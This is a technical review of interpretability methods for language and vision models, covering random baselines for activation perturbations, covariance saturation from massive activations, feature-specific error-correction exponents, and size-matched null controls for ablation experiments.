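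Subtraction can't be the whole explanation, because both difference directions subtract x. The content of the target may matter more once the original is weak. Halfway to a real activation, the stream contains two coherent sets of features at equal strength, and the second can determine the prediction. Halfway to a random vector, the original is just as weak, but there is no second coherent set of features. Along a mixture, the original stays at full strength while two other activations are added, one with its sign reversed. If so, the model does respond differently to real and random targets, but not because inactive features reach their thresholds sooner.

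Heimersheim has since become less confident in the original result. According to a note added to the post in September 2024, the baseline effects may largely explain the difference between real and random targets.

The two experiments are not directly comparable, however, because the first used individual curves for the last token of short texts at an early layer, while the second averaged over every position at layer 6. Lee and Heimersheim also examined some individual curves, where the advantage of mixtures over isotropic directions was less clear than in the averages.

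Averages are also weak evidence about plateaus. The mean KL curves start flat, but Lee reports that the mean L2 distance at the last layer grew linearly with small perturbations. The flat start could therefore come from KL divergence growing quadratically.

### How they changed the SAE result

Both mixtures had a larger effect than isotropic directions. For a small perturbation in a random direction, the expected KL divergence is a weighted average of the model's sensitivity to each principal direction of real activations. Isotropic directions weight these directions equally, while covariance-matched directions weight them approximately by their share of the variance. The result therefore suggests that GPT-2 small is, on the whole, more sensitive in directions where its activations vary more.

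Some of the directions with the most variance are exceptions. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* reports that the eight highest-variance directions in GPT-2 small moved the output by 0.12, compared with 0.56 for eight random directions. This can be compatible with the mixture result if the sensitive directions are the many with moderately high variance.

When Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's comparison, SAE reconstructions again disrupted the model's output much more than isotropic points at the same distance, but they did not look unusual compared with covariance-matched mixtures. At layer 6, reconstructions from SAEs of different sparsity produced nearly the same KL divergence as the mixtures. In other layers, the reconstructions were sometimes better and sometimes worse than the mixtures, and Lee and Heimersheim have no explanation for this variation.

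An SAE error removes part of the original activation, so the new baseline still doesn't match it exactly. If an SAE misses a feature, its error contains that feature with a negative sign. When the reconstruction is at right angles to its error, as in a least-squares fit, the cosine between the error and x is −ε/‖x‖, or −0.3 for an error 30% as long as the activation. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, with the mean subtracted, the cosine with x is −0.71 for a difference direction and 0 for a mixture. SAE errors lie between the two, so a reconstruction that does somewhat more damage than a mixture isn't necessarily pathological.

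*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* moved activations towards either a real activation from another text or the SAE reconstruction of that activation, rather than replacing activations with their reconstructions. The output changed most steeply at almost the same point in both cases, though slightly later on average for reconstructions. This is consistent with SAE errors being ordinary, but it is a weak test. Both directions subtract the same starting activation and their targets are mostly the same, so they would behave alike even if the SAE error were quite unusual.

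### SAE latents of different sparsity

Lee and Heimersheim also perturbed activations along the directions of individual SAE latents, choosing latents that sometimes activate but weren't active in the given text. They compared SAEs by L0, the average number of latents active per token, which is lower for sparser SAEs.

The experiment tested three types of sparse autoencoder (SAE). An ordinary SAE learns to reconstruct the activation. An end-to-end SAE learns to preserve the model's output, so it can leave out parts of the activation that don't affect the output. The third type learns to preserve both the output and the activations in later layers.

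For all three types of SAE, every latent direction tested had more effect on average than an isotropic direction, and SAEs with lower L0 had more influential latents. Whether the latents had more effect than covariance-matched mixtures depended on the SAE type and L0. A comparison with isotropic directions alone would have made all of these SAEs appear to find unusually influential directions.

Lee suggests that the pattern with L0 may arise simply because latents from sparser SAEs are closer to the top principal directions. This is plausible, since an SAE with few active latents has to use each one to explain more of the activation. Comparing latents with random directions that have the same variance would help to test this explanation.

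The ranking of the types was less expected, because end-to-end latents had the least effect on the output at about 30 active latents per token, even though that SAE was trained specifically to preserve the output. Lee and Heimersheim think its latents may be more isotropic, and so point more often in directions where activations vary little. They also caution that comparing SAEs at the same number of active latents (L0) may not be fair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at a given L0.

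The end-to-end SAEs' errors also behaved differently when Lee and Heimersheim extended each error beyond its actual length. For ordinary SAEs, the KL divergence curve stayed close to that of covariance-matched mixtures. For the two end-to-end types, which are trained on the output, KL divergence stayed low until a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. These SAEs make large errors in directions that have little effect at that size but a much larger effect at greater lengths.

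### When covariance matching selects one direction

A covariance-matched baseline works only if the covariance describes ordinary activations, but a few extreme values can dominate the covariance. Reblitz-Richardson encountered this problem when testing whether directions related to refusal lie within a subspace related to moral judgment. The test measures a direction's projection onto the subspace, or its cosine with another direction, and compares the result with a null distribution of the same measurement for random directions sampled to match the covariance of real activations.

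In two of the three models in the table, the null was close to its maximum. The participation ratio in the last two columns, (Σλ)²/Σλ², estimates how many directions share the variance. Each λ is the variance along one principal direction.

| Model | Largest coordinate's share of variance | 95th-percentile cosine between random directions | Participation ratio | After standardization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
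| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 0.995 | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.90 | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 0.26 | 43 | 94 |

A cosine of 0.995 is an angle of less than 6 degrees, so two meaningful directions in Qwen2.5-7B could be nearly parallel without looking closer than chance. Reblitz-Richardson calls such a null saturated. Isotropic directions in 4,096 dimensions have a 95th-percentile cosine of about 0.03, so even OLMo-3's covariance-matched directions are much more alike than isotropic ones.

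The cosine and the participation ratio are both consistent with a single principal direction that holds about 99% of the variance in Qwen and a little over 80% in Llama. Massive activations are a likely reason, since their coordinates keep nearly fixed ratios and so form one principal direction. Checking only the largest coordinate can therefore underestimate how much variance lies in one direction. One coordinate with 59% of the variance isn't enough to explain a cosine of 0.995, because if the other coordinates shared the remaining 41% evenly, the 95th-percentile cosine would be only about 0.74.

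Most models may be less extreme. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across its models.

### Repairing the null

Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation and then recompute both the directions and the null. The standard deviations come from tokens in the same format and position as those under study, excluding attention sinks.

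Excluding the sinks matters because they can account for almost all of a coordinate's standard deviation. Suppose a coordinate is 300 at sink tokens, which are one token in a hundred, and varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 at the rest. Its standard deviation over all tokens is about 30, and dividing by 30 would leave ordinary tokens with a spread of only 0.03 in that coordinate. With the sinks excluded, the standard deviation is 1, so dividing by it leaves the spread of ordinary tokens unchanged.

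Standardization spread the variance in Qwen and Llama over dozens of directions. OLMo-3 served as a check because its activations had no dominant coordinate. As expected, standardization didn't change the conclusion for that model.

Instead of standardizing the coordinates, one can remove every coordinate that holds more than 5% of the variance, but the two repairs can give conflicting results. In one test of a refusal direction, standardization gave a projection of 0.20, above the controls at 0.10. Removing the high-variance coordinates gave 0.21, below controls of 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson recommends changing the prompt format or token position when the results conflict, since neither repair can then be trusted. Standardization can also remove differences in variance that reflect real structure.

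These results concern geometric tests, which compare directions without running the perturbed model. They come from one research program, which demonstrated saturation in only two models. The geometry still affects perturbation experiments that draw directions from the same covariance.

A covariance-matched mixture doesn't avoid saturation. Subtracting two independent random vectors doubles the covariance but leaves its principal directions unchanged. If one principal direction holds 99% of the variance, nearly every mixture points along it or opposite to it. A hundred random draws would then mostly test that direction and its opposite, and their similar results could be mistaken for a precise baseline.

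The bias could make a tested direction look more or less important than it is. If the dominant direction mainly lengthens the activation, the next normalization step removes most of its effect, and the model will seem sensitive to almost any other direction by comparison. But if moving along the dominant direction makes an ordinary token resemble an attention sink, the baseline could disrupt the model so much that a meaningful direction's effect looks small.

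Standardization alone doesn't remove the dominant direction from random perturbations. After drawing a vector in the standardized space, the experimenter has to multiply each coordinate by its standard deviation before adding the vector to a real activation, which restores the original covariance. Excluding sinks when estimating the covariance does change the draws. If a large coordinate remains at ordinary tokens, the experimenter can remove it from the directions or report results with and without it.

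The difference between two ordinary tokens' activations contains no massive activation, even if sinks dominate the covariance of the whole sample. Real mixtures should therefore behave differently from covariance-matched ones when the covariance is saturated. In GPT-2 small the two had almost the same effect, so there is no sign that saturation distorted Lee and Heimersheim's result. Computing the cosines between a few hundred random draws would test for saturation directly, without running the model.

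Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use a version of the real mixture as their strictest baseline. They average 30 differences between randomly paired activations, much as researchers do to build concept directions, but without a shared concept. An average of many random differences is approximately normal and keeps the covariance of the activations, so it is in effect a covariance-matched mixture. They take activations from the last token of five-token prompts, which keeps the first token's massive activations out of the average.

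### Controls that resemble the treatment

The choice of random baseline hardly seems to matter for some outcomes. Hu and colleagues found that the half-distance correction raised the correct answer's margin by 2.15. In their two random controls, isotropic changes of the same length raised it by 0.013, and changes at right angles to the correction lowered it by 0.005. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), steering vectors moved behaviour by 0.124 on average, while three kinds of random control stayed near zero.

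We should expect averages near zero, however, because these outcomes can be positive or negative. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, and for small changes their effects on a margin cancel. The model could be quite sensitive to random directions and still show no average effect, so for a signed outcome the spread of the random results is a better baseline than their mean. KL divergence is never negative, so this cancellation doesn't occur.

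Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) report that spread in *SteerCheck* for a steering vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They compared the vector with 320 directions from each of three random baselines. The vector had an effect of 4.23 on a score comparing two possible answers.

| Baseline | 95th percentile of effect | Draws above 4.23 | Draws with cosine of at least 0.5 to the steering vector |
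|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Within the top eight principal directions | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Contrasts with random signs | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The steering vector passed their significance test against the first two baselines but not the third. The steering vector was an average of differences between paired examples, and for the third baseline they randomly flipped the sign of each difference before averaging. This was meant to remove the concept while keeping the rest of the construction the same.

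Many of the resulting vectors still pointed along the original. Random signs shrink the component that the differences share and the other components by a similar factor, so scaling the average back to full size restores much of the shared component, sometimes with its sign reversed. Using more pairs doesn't help, because all the components shrink with the square root of the number of pairs. All four random vectors that beat the steering vector had cosines of at least 0.80 with it.

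Failing to beat this baseline is therefore weak evidence that the steering vector lacks a specific effect, because the directions it failed to beat were nearly copies of it. As with a saturated covariance, the control is meant to be stricter but contains much of what it should exclude. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines between the random directions and the steering vector along with the result.

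Isotropic directions have the opposite weakness. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) argues that at equal norm they do less damage than a real intervention, and so lengthens the random vector until both change the output probabilities by the same amount. Luo and colleagues use a similar match, with KL divergence measured on unrelated prompts. For small changes of length c along a unit vector v,

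KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are in each direction. Equal length fixes c but lets vᵀFv vary. Equal KL divergence fixes the whole product, which allows a test of whether a steering vector changes one behaviour more than its general disruption of the model would explain.

This kind of matching is unsuitable for measuring sensitivity itself. The experiments on GPT-2 small measured how much the output changes over a given distance, and lengthening the weaker directions until their effects matched would have removed the difference under study.

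## Whether feature directions end the plateau sooner than other directions

A direction can end the plateau sooner than an isotropic random baseline just because activations vary a lot along it. To show that a model responds specially to its own features, an experimenter has to compare feature directions with other directions at the same perturbation length and with similar covariance. Results so far suggest a small special response, but they depend on which directions count as candidate features.

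### Activations assembled from SAE latents

If activations are sums of features, and SAE latents are those features, then a new sum of latents should behave like a real activation. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They encoded a real activation with an SAE, replaced its active latents with others at the same strengths, and decoded the result. The simplest version used arbitrary latents. Another matched sparsity by drawing each replacement from ten latents that were active about as often as the original.

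The most elaborate version also matched cosine similarities. Real activations had about 21 active latents on average, and the strongest made up about half of the total. Giglemiani and colleagues replaced the strongest latent with one whose cosine similarity to it was close to 0.42, the average cosine similarity between two real activations after subtracting the SAE's fixed vector. They then replaced each remaining latent with one that had the same cosine similarity to the new strongest latent as the original had to the old one.

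They moved real activations towards each kind of target, starting just before the second layer of GPT-2 small, and recorded where the last layer's L2 distance rose most steeply.

| Target | Length moved at the steepest rise | Share of the way to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 52% |
| Latents matched for sparsity and cosine similarity | 21.7 | 56% |
| Latents matched for sparsity | 24.9 | 57% |
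| Arbitrary latents | 25.7 | 55% |
| Covariance-matched random vector | 26.2 | 65% |

Measured by length, the targets matched for both properties came closest to real activations. But choosing a strongest latent that resembles the original also puts the target nearer to the starting activation. When Giglemiani and colleagues measured the share of the distance instead, most of the advantage over sparsity matching disappeared. They describe both matched versions as better than arbitrary latents on this measure too, but in their figures arbitrary latents were slightly closer to real activations.

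The unit matters even more for the arbitrary latents. Measured by length, they hardly differ from covariance-matched random vectors, but measured by share, they are much closer to real activations, because the latents lie farther from the starting point.

Giglemiani and colleagues then moved the synthetic activations towards random targets. They measured each plateau's width as the distance moved before the last layer's L2 distance passed 20. Real activations had the widest plateaus. Synthetic activations matched for both properties had plateaus about as narrow as those around random vectors, and synthetic activations matched for sparsity alone had the narrowest.

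SAE reconstructions of real activations also had plateaus, even though they, like the synthetic activations, consist only of latents and a fixed vector. The synthetic activations therefore probably contain suitable latents but combine them unrealistically. For example, their construction ignores which latents tend to occur together.

The fixed threshold of 20 adds some uncertainty because the L2 distance grew linearly before the steep rise, at a rate that varied between perturbations. If the output moves twice as fast from one starting point as from another, it reaches 20 with a perturbation half as long, even if the steep rise comes no earlier.

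### Why error correction would favour features

Features in superposition overlap, so an active feature causes small false readings on inactive ones. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower limit for this interference. If a model stores F features in d dimensions and reads them out linearly, the mean squared false reading from one active feature of strength 1 is at least

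(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

For 16,384 features in the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma-2-9B, this gives a typical false reading of at least 0.015. If a hundred features are active and their contributions are unrelated, the total is about 0.15, or 15% of an active feature's strength.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show why a deep network would need to remove this interference. They design networks that compute logical functions of many on/off features in superposition, where uncorrected errors could grow exponentially with depth. They prove that a single MLP layer can shrink the false readings by a large factor while preserving the features, as long as there are at most about d^1.5 features, ignoring logarithmic factors. Alternating between computation layers and correction layers then keeps the error small at any reasonable depth. They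 regard the plateaus in GPT-2 as only weak evidence that trained models do something similar.

A correction layer has to suppress small readings on many features while preserving a large reading on one. A network with such layers should therefore respond more to a perturbation along one feature than to a perturbation of the same length spread over several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction.

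### Blending two directions

To test for it, they compared pairs of candidate feature directions with blends of the two. (They call the blends "mixtures", but these are unrelated to the mixture directions in the previous section.) They made the two directions perpendicular to each other and to the activation, then formed

d(φ) = cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂

and rotated the activation towards d(φ) at constant norm. By default, they perturbed layer 2 and measured the L2 distance at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this distance passes a threshold.

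Directions differ in sensitivity by up to 70-fold in KL divergence, so no single threshold suits them all. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim set a separate threshold for each pair of directions at half the weaker direction's maximum, a level both are certain to reach.

They assume that the response depends on the perturbation's component along each direction, raised to a power p and added up. The plateau-breaking angle α of a blend then satisfies

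(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

where α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles of the two directions alone. Each fraction compares the component along one direction with the amount of that direction that would break the plateau by itself. Plotted against each other, the two fractions trace a quarter circle when p = 2 and bulge outwards towards a square as p increases. This curve is called a superellipse.

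Suppose both directions break the plateau at the same angle, α₀. In an even blend, cos φ and sin φ are both 1/√2, so the equation becomes

sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin α₀

At p = 2 the factor is 1, so the even blend breaks the plateau at the same angle as either direction alone. At p = 2.4 the factor is about 1.06, so if each direction alone breaks the plateau at 40 degrees, the blend breaks it at about 43 degrees. If each direction had a completely independent threshold, p would be infinite, the factor would be 1.41, and the blend would break the plateau at about 65 degrees.

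Dividing by α₁ and α₂ removes any difference in sensitivity between the two directions, so p measures only how blends of the two compare with the directions themselves. The exponent also doesn't depend on how steeply the output changes. If we square both the L2 distance and the threshold, every plateau-breaking angle stays the same. So the flat start of a KL curve can't create a high exponent, and a high exponent isn't evidence of a plateau.

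### The measured exponents

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of candidate feature direction in Gemma-2-9B. Each contrastive direction is the average difference in activations between at least 30 matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The 33 contrastive directions cover 14 concepts such as gender and wealth, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. The SAE directions are those of the 33 most active latents. The third kind comes from MELBO, a method that searches for directions that change a later layer's activations as much as possible, without using labelled prompts.

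They compared these with isotropic random directions, the top principal directions of real activations (PCA), and random-difference directions. The last column below shows the extra sin α that an even blend would need at the mean exponent.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra needed for an even blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
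| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The intervals for contrastive directions and SAE latents lie above those of all three controls. The evidence for MELBO directions is weaker, since their interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps those of the controls. Even for contrastive directions, a perturbation along a blend has to be only about 6% larger than one along a pure direction to end the plateau.

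Random-difference directions are the strictest control, matching contrastive directions in everything except a shared concept. If covariance or averaging caused the high exponents, random-difference directions should have high exponents too.

The random differences don't perfectly match the contrastive directions because they come from web text, while the contrastive directions come from translations, code and prompts written by a language model. Pairing those same texts at random would remove this mismatch.

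The contrastive result also holds in five other models: Llama-3.1-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen3-1.7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Aya-Expanse-8B. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and several changes to the method, including other layers, a straight-line perturbation instead of a rotation, and thresholds half or twice as high. The replication tested only contrastive directions, and the SAE result comes from a single layer of Gemma-2-9B.

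#### Effects that partly cancel

Exponents slightly above 2 could also arise without any special sensitivity to features. Suppose the network is linear, and the two directions, x and y, have downstream effects with a cosine of c. If we measure x and y in units of their own thresholds, the blends that reach the threshold satisfy

x² + y² + 2cxy = 1

An even blend then needs 1/√(1 + c) times as much perturbation as a pure direction. If c is −0.11, the effects partly cancel and the factor is 1.06, the same as for a superellipse with p = 2.4. The two curves differ by about 1% elsewhere, which is comparable to the fitting error (1.2% for the wealth and gender directions). A good fit to the superellipse therefore doesn't rule out this explanation.

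The random-difference control doesn't exclude this explanation either. The sign of a random difference is arbitrary, so effects should cancel about as often as they reinforce each other. Contrastive directions have consistent signs, such as from English to another language. But there is no obvious reason why the effects of hundreds of mostly unrelated pairs would tend to cancel, so this explanation is more plausible for individual pairs than for the average.

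Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe only blends that add the two directions. Subtracting one direction instead would test whether the two directions' effects cancel in those blends. If they do, the effects would then reinforce each other, and the fitted exponent would fall below 2. If the model is separately sensitive to each feature, whether its direction is added or subtracted, the exponent should stay above 2.

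### Rotating away from features

If high exponents come from alignment with features, they should fall as the directions turn away from the features. For 40 contrastive pairs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually tilted each direction towards a random perpendicular one. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

They repeated this in a toy network whose true features they knew. The network has 1,024 neurons and removes noise from inputs in which two out of 4,096 to 16,384 features are active. The true feature directions had exponents of 3 to 3.4, and the exponent again fell towards 2 as the directions turned away from the true features.

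In the toy network, directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features had exponents of 2.3 to 2.6, close to those of contrastive directions in language models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that contrastive directions only approximate features, and that the true features of language models may have higher exponents. This is plausible, but it assumes that misalignment has a similar effect in both kinds of network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the exact values because the toy network has only two layers, on/off features and an unusual activation function, tanh³. That function shrinks small inputs almost to zero, so the network inherently responds more strongly to concentrated perturbations.

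The formula underestimates the toy network's sensitivity to directions spread over many features. In the version with 8,192 features, two feature directions broke the plateau at lengths of 4.1 and 4.3, their even blend at 4.70 and isotropic random directions at 5.93. With the exponent of 2.91 that the researchers fitted to a pair in this network, the formula correctly predicts about 4.7 for the blend. But if we extend it to a random direction spread equally over all 8,192 features, it predicts about 15, far above the measured 5.93. Interference is also spread over many features, so an exponent fitted to pairs can greatly overestimate how well a network suppresses it.

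Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim drew the toy network's main weights at random and fitted only two scaling factors, so the experiment doesn't show that training produces error correction. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), they trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a simple nonlinear function, ReLU, to each of 100 inputs. With the usual squared-error loss, it learned only half of the functions. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. It assigned each input a group of five to seven neurons, and the groups overlapped.

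Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, at least with a suitable loss. But this network has only one hidden layer, and it is still unknown whether error-correcting layers appear in deeper trained networks.

### More features than dimensions

An exponent of 2 would be a problem for feature-specific error correction. When p = 2, the squared components combine so that the response to a direction d depends only on dᵀAd, where the matrix A combines the contributions of all the features. A has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the residual stream has dimensions, however many features there are.

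Suppose a plane contains three equally important features, along lines 60 degrees apart. For any unit vector in the plane, the squared components along these lines add up to 1.5. The model is then equally sensitive to every direction in the plane, so its sensitivity doesn't show which directions are features.

Giving the features different weights doesn't solve the problem, because the model then becomes more sensitive to some blends of its strongest features than to its weakest feature. This happens even when there are fewer features than dimensions.

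An exponent p above 2 removes this limit, but it doesn't guarantee that features are the most sensitive directions. In the example with three features, the model is most sensitive halfway between features when p is between 2 and 4, and along the features only when p is above 4. Features in a high-dimensional space can overlap much less than these three, so a smaller exponent may be enough there.

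The number of features also can't show, on its own, whether a network computes in superposition. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that several mechanisms are compatible with a layer much narrower than its number of features.

### Other readings of a high exponent

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that even if plateaus reflect only general robustness, the difference between candidate features and controls still shows that the network treats some directions preferentially. The results could look similar if layers instead move activations back towards the surface where real activations lie, but then p would not measure how well a direction matches a feature.

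Another kind of correction could make some directions more sensitive than others. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that a layer cancels some subspaces of the previous layer's output and reinforces others. They suggest that layers add candidate features and later layers remove the inappropriate ones. A perturbation in a reinforced subspace could then have a larger effect for reasons unrelated to interference. However, selective correction of whole subspaces would not by itself explain why pure directions have more effect than their blends.

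Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that an exponent p above 2 appears to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient. They searched for directions that maximize p, hoping to find features without labelled examples. In preliminary experiments, the search found directions with high exponents that didn't otherwise behave like features.

Steering is a separate way to check what a direction means. In Gemma-2-9B, the wealth direction produced stories about poverty, the gender direction produced feminine wording, and their blend produced both. But many directions change the output if the perturbation is large enough. *Many Are My Names* (2026) scaled isotropic random directions to strengths drawn from real SAE latents. At the three layers tested, 72%, 60% and 40% of the random directions changed the output consistently enough to pass the paper's filter.

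The random directions had much less coherent effects than real latents. Between 69% and 85% of them fell into an "indistinct" category, compared with 21% to 26% of the latents, and none brought out the model's assistant persona as the latents did. This suggests that the content of those latents matters, not just their size.

Comparing feature directions with isotropic ones doesn't fully answer the question, because isotropic directions don't reflect how activations vary. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) warns that they may disrupt predictions just because they point away from the region where real activations lie. Its stricter control keeps the position and length of each perturbation but uses the directions of 20 other latents from the same SAE. If the chosen latent has an effect that the others lack, neither the length of the perturbation nor the use of an SAE direction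 can explain it.

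## Size-matched controls for ablation

Experimenters can choose the length of a steering vector, but the size of the change an ablation makes depends on the component they remove. Zero-ablating a head whose output has norm 10 moves the residual stream ten times as far as zero-ablating one whose output has norm 1. A ranking of components by ablation damage therefore partly reflects the size of their outputs.

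A component may matter because its output to the residual stream is large. But researchers usually conclude from an ablation that the model needed the information the component supplied. To support that conclusion, they need to show that a different displacement of the same length, at the same place, does less damage.

### Removing outlier dimensions

Outlier dimensions are an extreme case. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found that deleting two or three dimensions can severely degrade the performance of BERT and its relatives, transformers that predict masked words. These models normalize at the end of each layer, so setting a dimension's learned scale and shift to zero throughout the model zeroes that coordinate in every layer's output. For comparison, the researchers deleted the same number of ordinary dimensions at random and averaged the loss over 1,000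 draws.

| Model | Loss when intact | Worst outlier deleted | All outliers deleted | As many ordinary dimensions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 3.33 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 3.22 | 5.49 | 2.29 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 3.21 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 5.23 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

The control matches the number of dimensions but not the size of the displacement. If an outlier coordinate is 20 times as large as an ordinary one, deleting it moves the activation as far as deleting 400 ordinary coordinates, more than half of BERT-base's 768. The near-zero damage in the last column therefore doesn't show that the outliers carry special content.

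Other results in the same paper are harder to explain by size. BERT-base has two outlier dimensions, 308 and 381. In models fine-tuned for particular tasks, deleting 308 lowered the score on a sentence-similarity task by 23.4 points and on a grammar task by 2.2. Deleting 381 lowered the same scores by 4.4 and 22.2. If size alone explained these drops, deleting the same dimension would do more damage on both tasks, unless fine-tuning greatly changed the dimensions' sizes.

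The model can also learn to work without these two dimensions. When Kovaleva and colleagues deleted them before fine-tuning, no task's score fell by more than 2.9 points, whereas deleting them after fine-tuning lowered scores by up to 44.1 points.

#### Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues compared two ways of removing massive activations. Setting these few values to zero ruined the model's predictions, but setting them to their averages did almost no harm. They concluded that massive activations act as fixed biases.

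Zeroing a massive activation changes it far more than setting it to its mean. Suppose the activation averages 2,000, with a standard deviation of 50 across texts. Zeroing it moves it by about 2,000, while setting it to its mean typically moves it by about 50. The small damage from using the mean therefore shows mainly that the value hardly varies. Shi and colleagues found that the whole activation at these tokens stays much the same for very different inputs. They also improved performance on several tasks by making it less rigid, so the model doesn't need it to stay exactly as it is.

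*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeated both interventions to check whether the fixed-bias account always holds. It took the averages from one dataset and applied them to three others, so the replacement could succeed only if the values stay nearly constant across different kinds of text. It found that zeroing massive activations doesn't cause a collapse in every model, so a model doesn't always depend on its very large values.

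A size-matched control for zeroing a massive activation is hard to build. Doubling the value moves the activation as far as zeroing it, in the opposite direction, but rotates it much less. If the other coordinates have a combined norm of 100, zeroing a value of 2,000 rotates the activation by 87 degrees, while doubling it rotates the activation by only 1.4 degrees. After normalization, the doubling would barely change the next block's input.

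### Shuffling the perturbation

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, developed a control that matches each ablation in length and place. They tested it on image classifiers, not language models. MambaVision combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which carry information along a sequence in a running state instead of using attention. For each block, the procedure is as follows:

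1. Average the block's output over 256 reference images and all token positions to get μ.
2. For each token of each test image, subtract the block's actual output from μ to get Δ, the displacement that mean ablation would add.
3. Shuffle the channels (coordinates) of Δ and add the result to the block's normal output. The same random permutation applies to every token and image.
4. Repeat with ten different permutations and average the accuracy.
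5. Subtract the accuracy under the real ablation from this average.

Shuffling leaves the length of Δ unchanged at every token but destroys its relation to what the block computed. Kousar and Zia call the shuffled version a size-matched null, and they call the difference in step 5 the content effect, C. A positive C means the real ablation did more damage than the null. As a check, they used a sign-flip null, which keeps every value of Δ in its own channel but multiplies each channel by +1 or −1 at random.

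Using ten permutations matters because a single one can give a misleading result. For the first block of Swin-T, a comparison model that uses only attention, C was +1.65 percentage points with one permutation and +0.32 with ten.

The reference images matter too. When Kousar and Zia ran MambaVision-T on larger images, C averaged +0.23 points with means from images of that size and −0.005 with means from the original, smaller images. An unsuitable μ adds an irrelevant displacement to both the ablation and the null, which can hide the difference between them.

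#### Content effects in three image classifiers

Kousar and Zia used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Their other comparison model, DeiT-Small, also uses only attention. The figures below are in percentage points of accuracy, except for the content share.

| | MambaVision-T | Swin-T | DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average damage from ablating one block | 0.34 | 1.66 | 2.10 |
| C averaged over blocks | −0.016 | +0.071 | −0.108 |
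| Largest C where the ablation did more damage | +0.19 | +1.01 | +4.22 |
| Largest C where the null did more damage | −0.16 | −1.25 | −8.75 |
| Blocks with a significant C | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Content share | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.91 |

For MambaVision-T, the 90% interval for the average C runs from −0.044 to +0.016, well within the ±0.10 margin that Kousar and Zia fixed before the ten-permutation runs. But large effects of opposite sign can cancel in an average. DeiT-Small's average is only −0.108, although C reaches several points in some of its layers. The results for individual blocks are therefore better evidence that the nulls reproduce most of the damage in MambaVision-T.

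The effects are also small partly because the damage is small. A block that costs 0.1 points can't have a content effect of 1 point. To adjust for this, Kousar and Zia define the content share as

R = √(ΣC² / Σd²)

where d is the damage from ablating each block, and they subtract an estimate of sampling noise from C². R is 0 if the nulls reproduce the damage of every block and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage itself. By this measure, MambaVision-T is similar to Swin-T and far below DeiT-Small.

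The difference between the two attention-only models depends almost entirely on their first blocks. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the real ablation caused a drop of 1.4 points and the null caused a drop of 10.1, and this layer accounts for about three-quarters of ΣC². In Swin-T, the first block accounts for most of Σd². Excluding the first blocks from the per-block results gives a content share of about 0.46 for DeiT-Small and 0.43 for Swin-T. A high content share can also come from a null that does too much damage, so it isn't always evidence that content matters.

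#### How size and place affect a ranking

Removing one attention block from MambaVision-T lowered the score by 1.13 points, more than removing any other block, but its size-matched null lowered the score by 1.29. Removing this block also caused the largest displacement of any block, at 0.30 of the residual stream's norm. Without the null, the ablation ranking could have misled an experimenter into calling this block the most important in the model.

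The effect of an ablation depends on its position as well as its size. At a relative size of about 0.19, ablating one attention block caused a drop of 0.58 points, while ablating one Mamba block caused a drop of 0.08. The stream seems several times more sensitive at the positions of attention blocks. Since MambaVision puts its Mamba blocks before its attention blocks within each stage, this difference could be an effect of depth.

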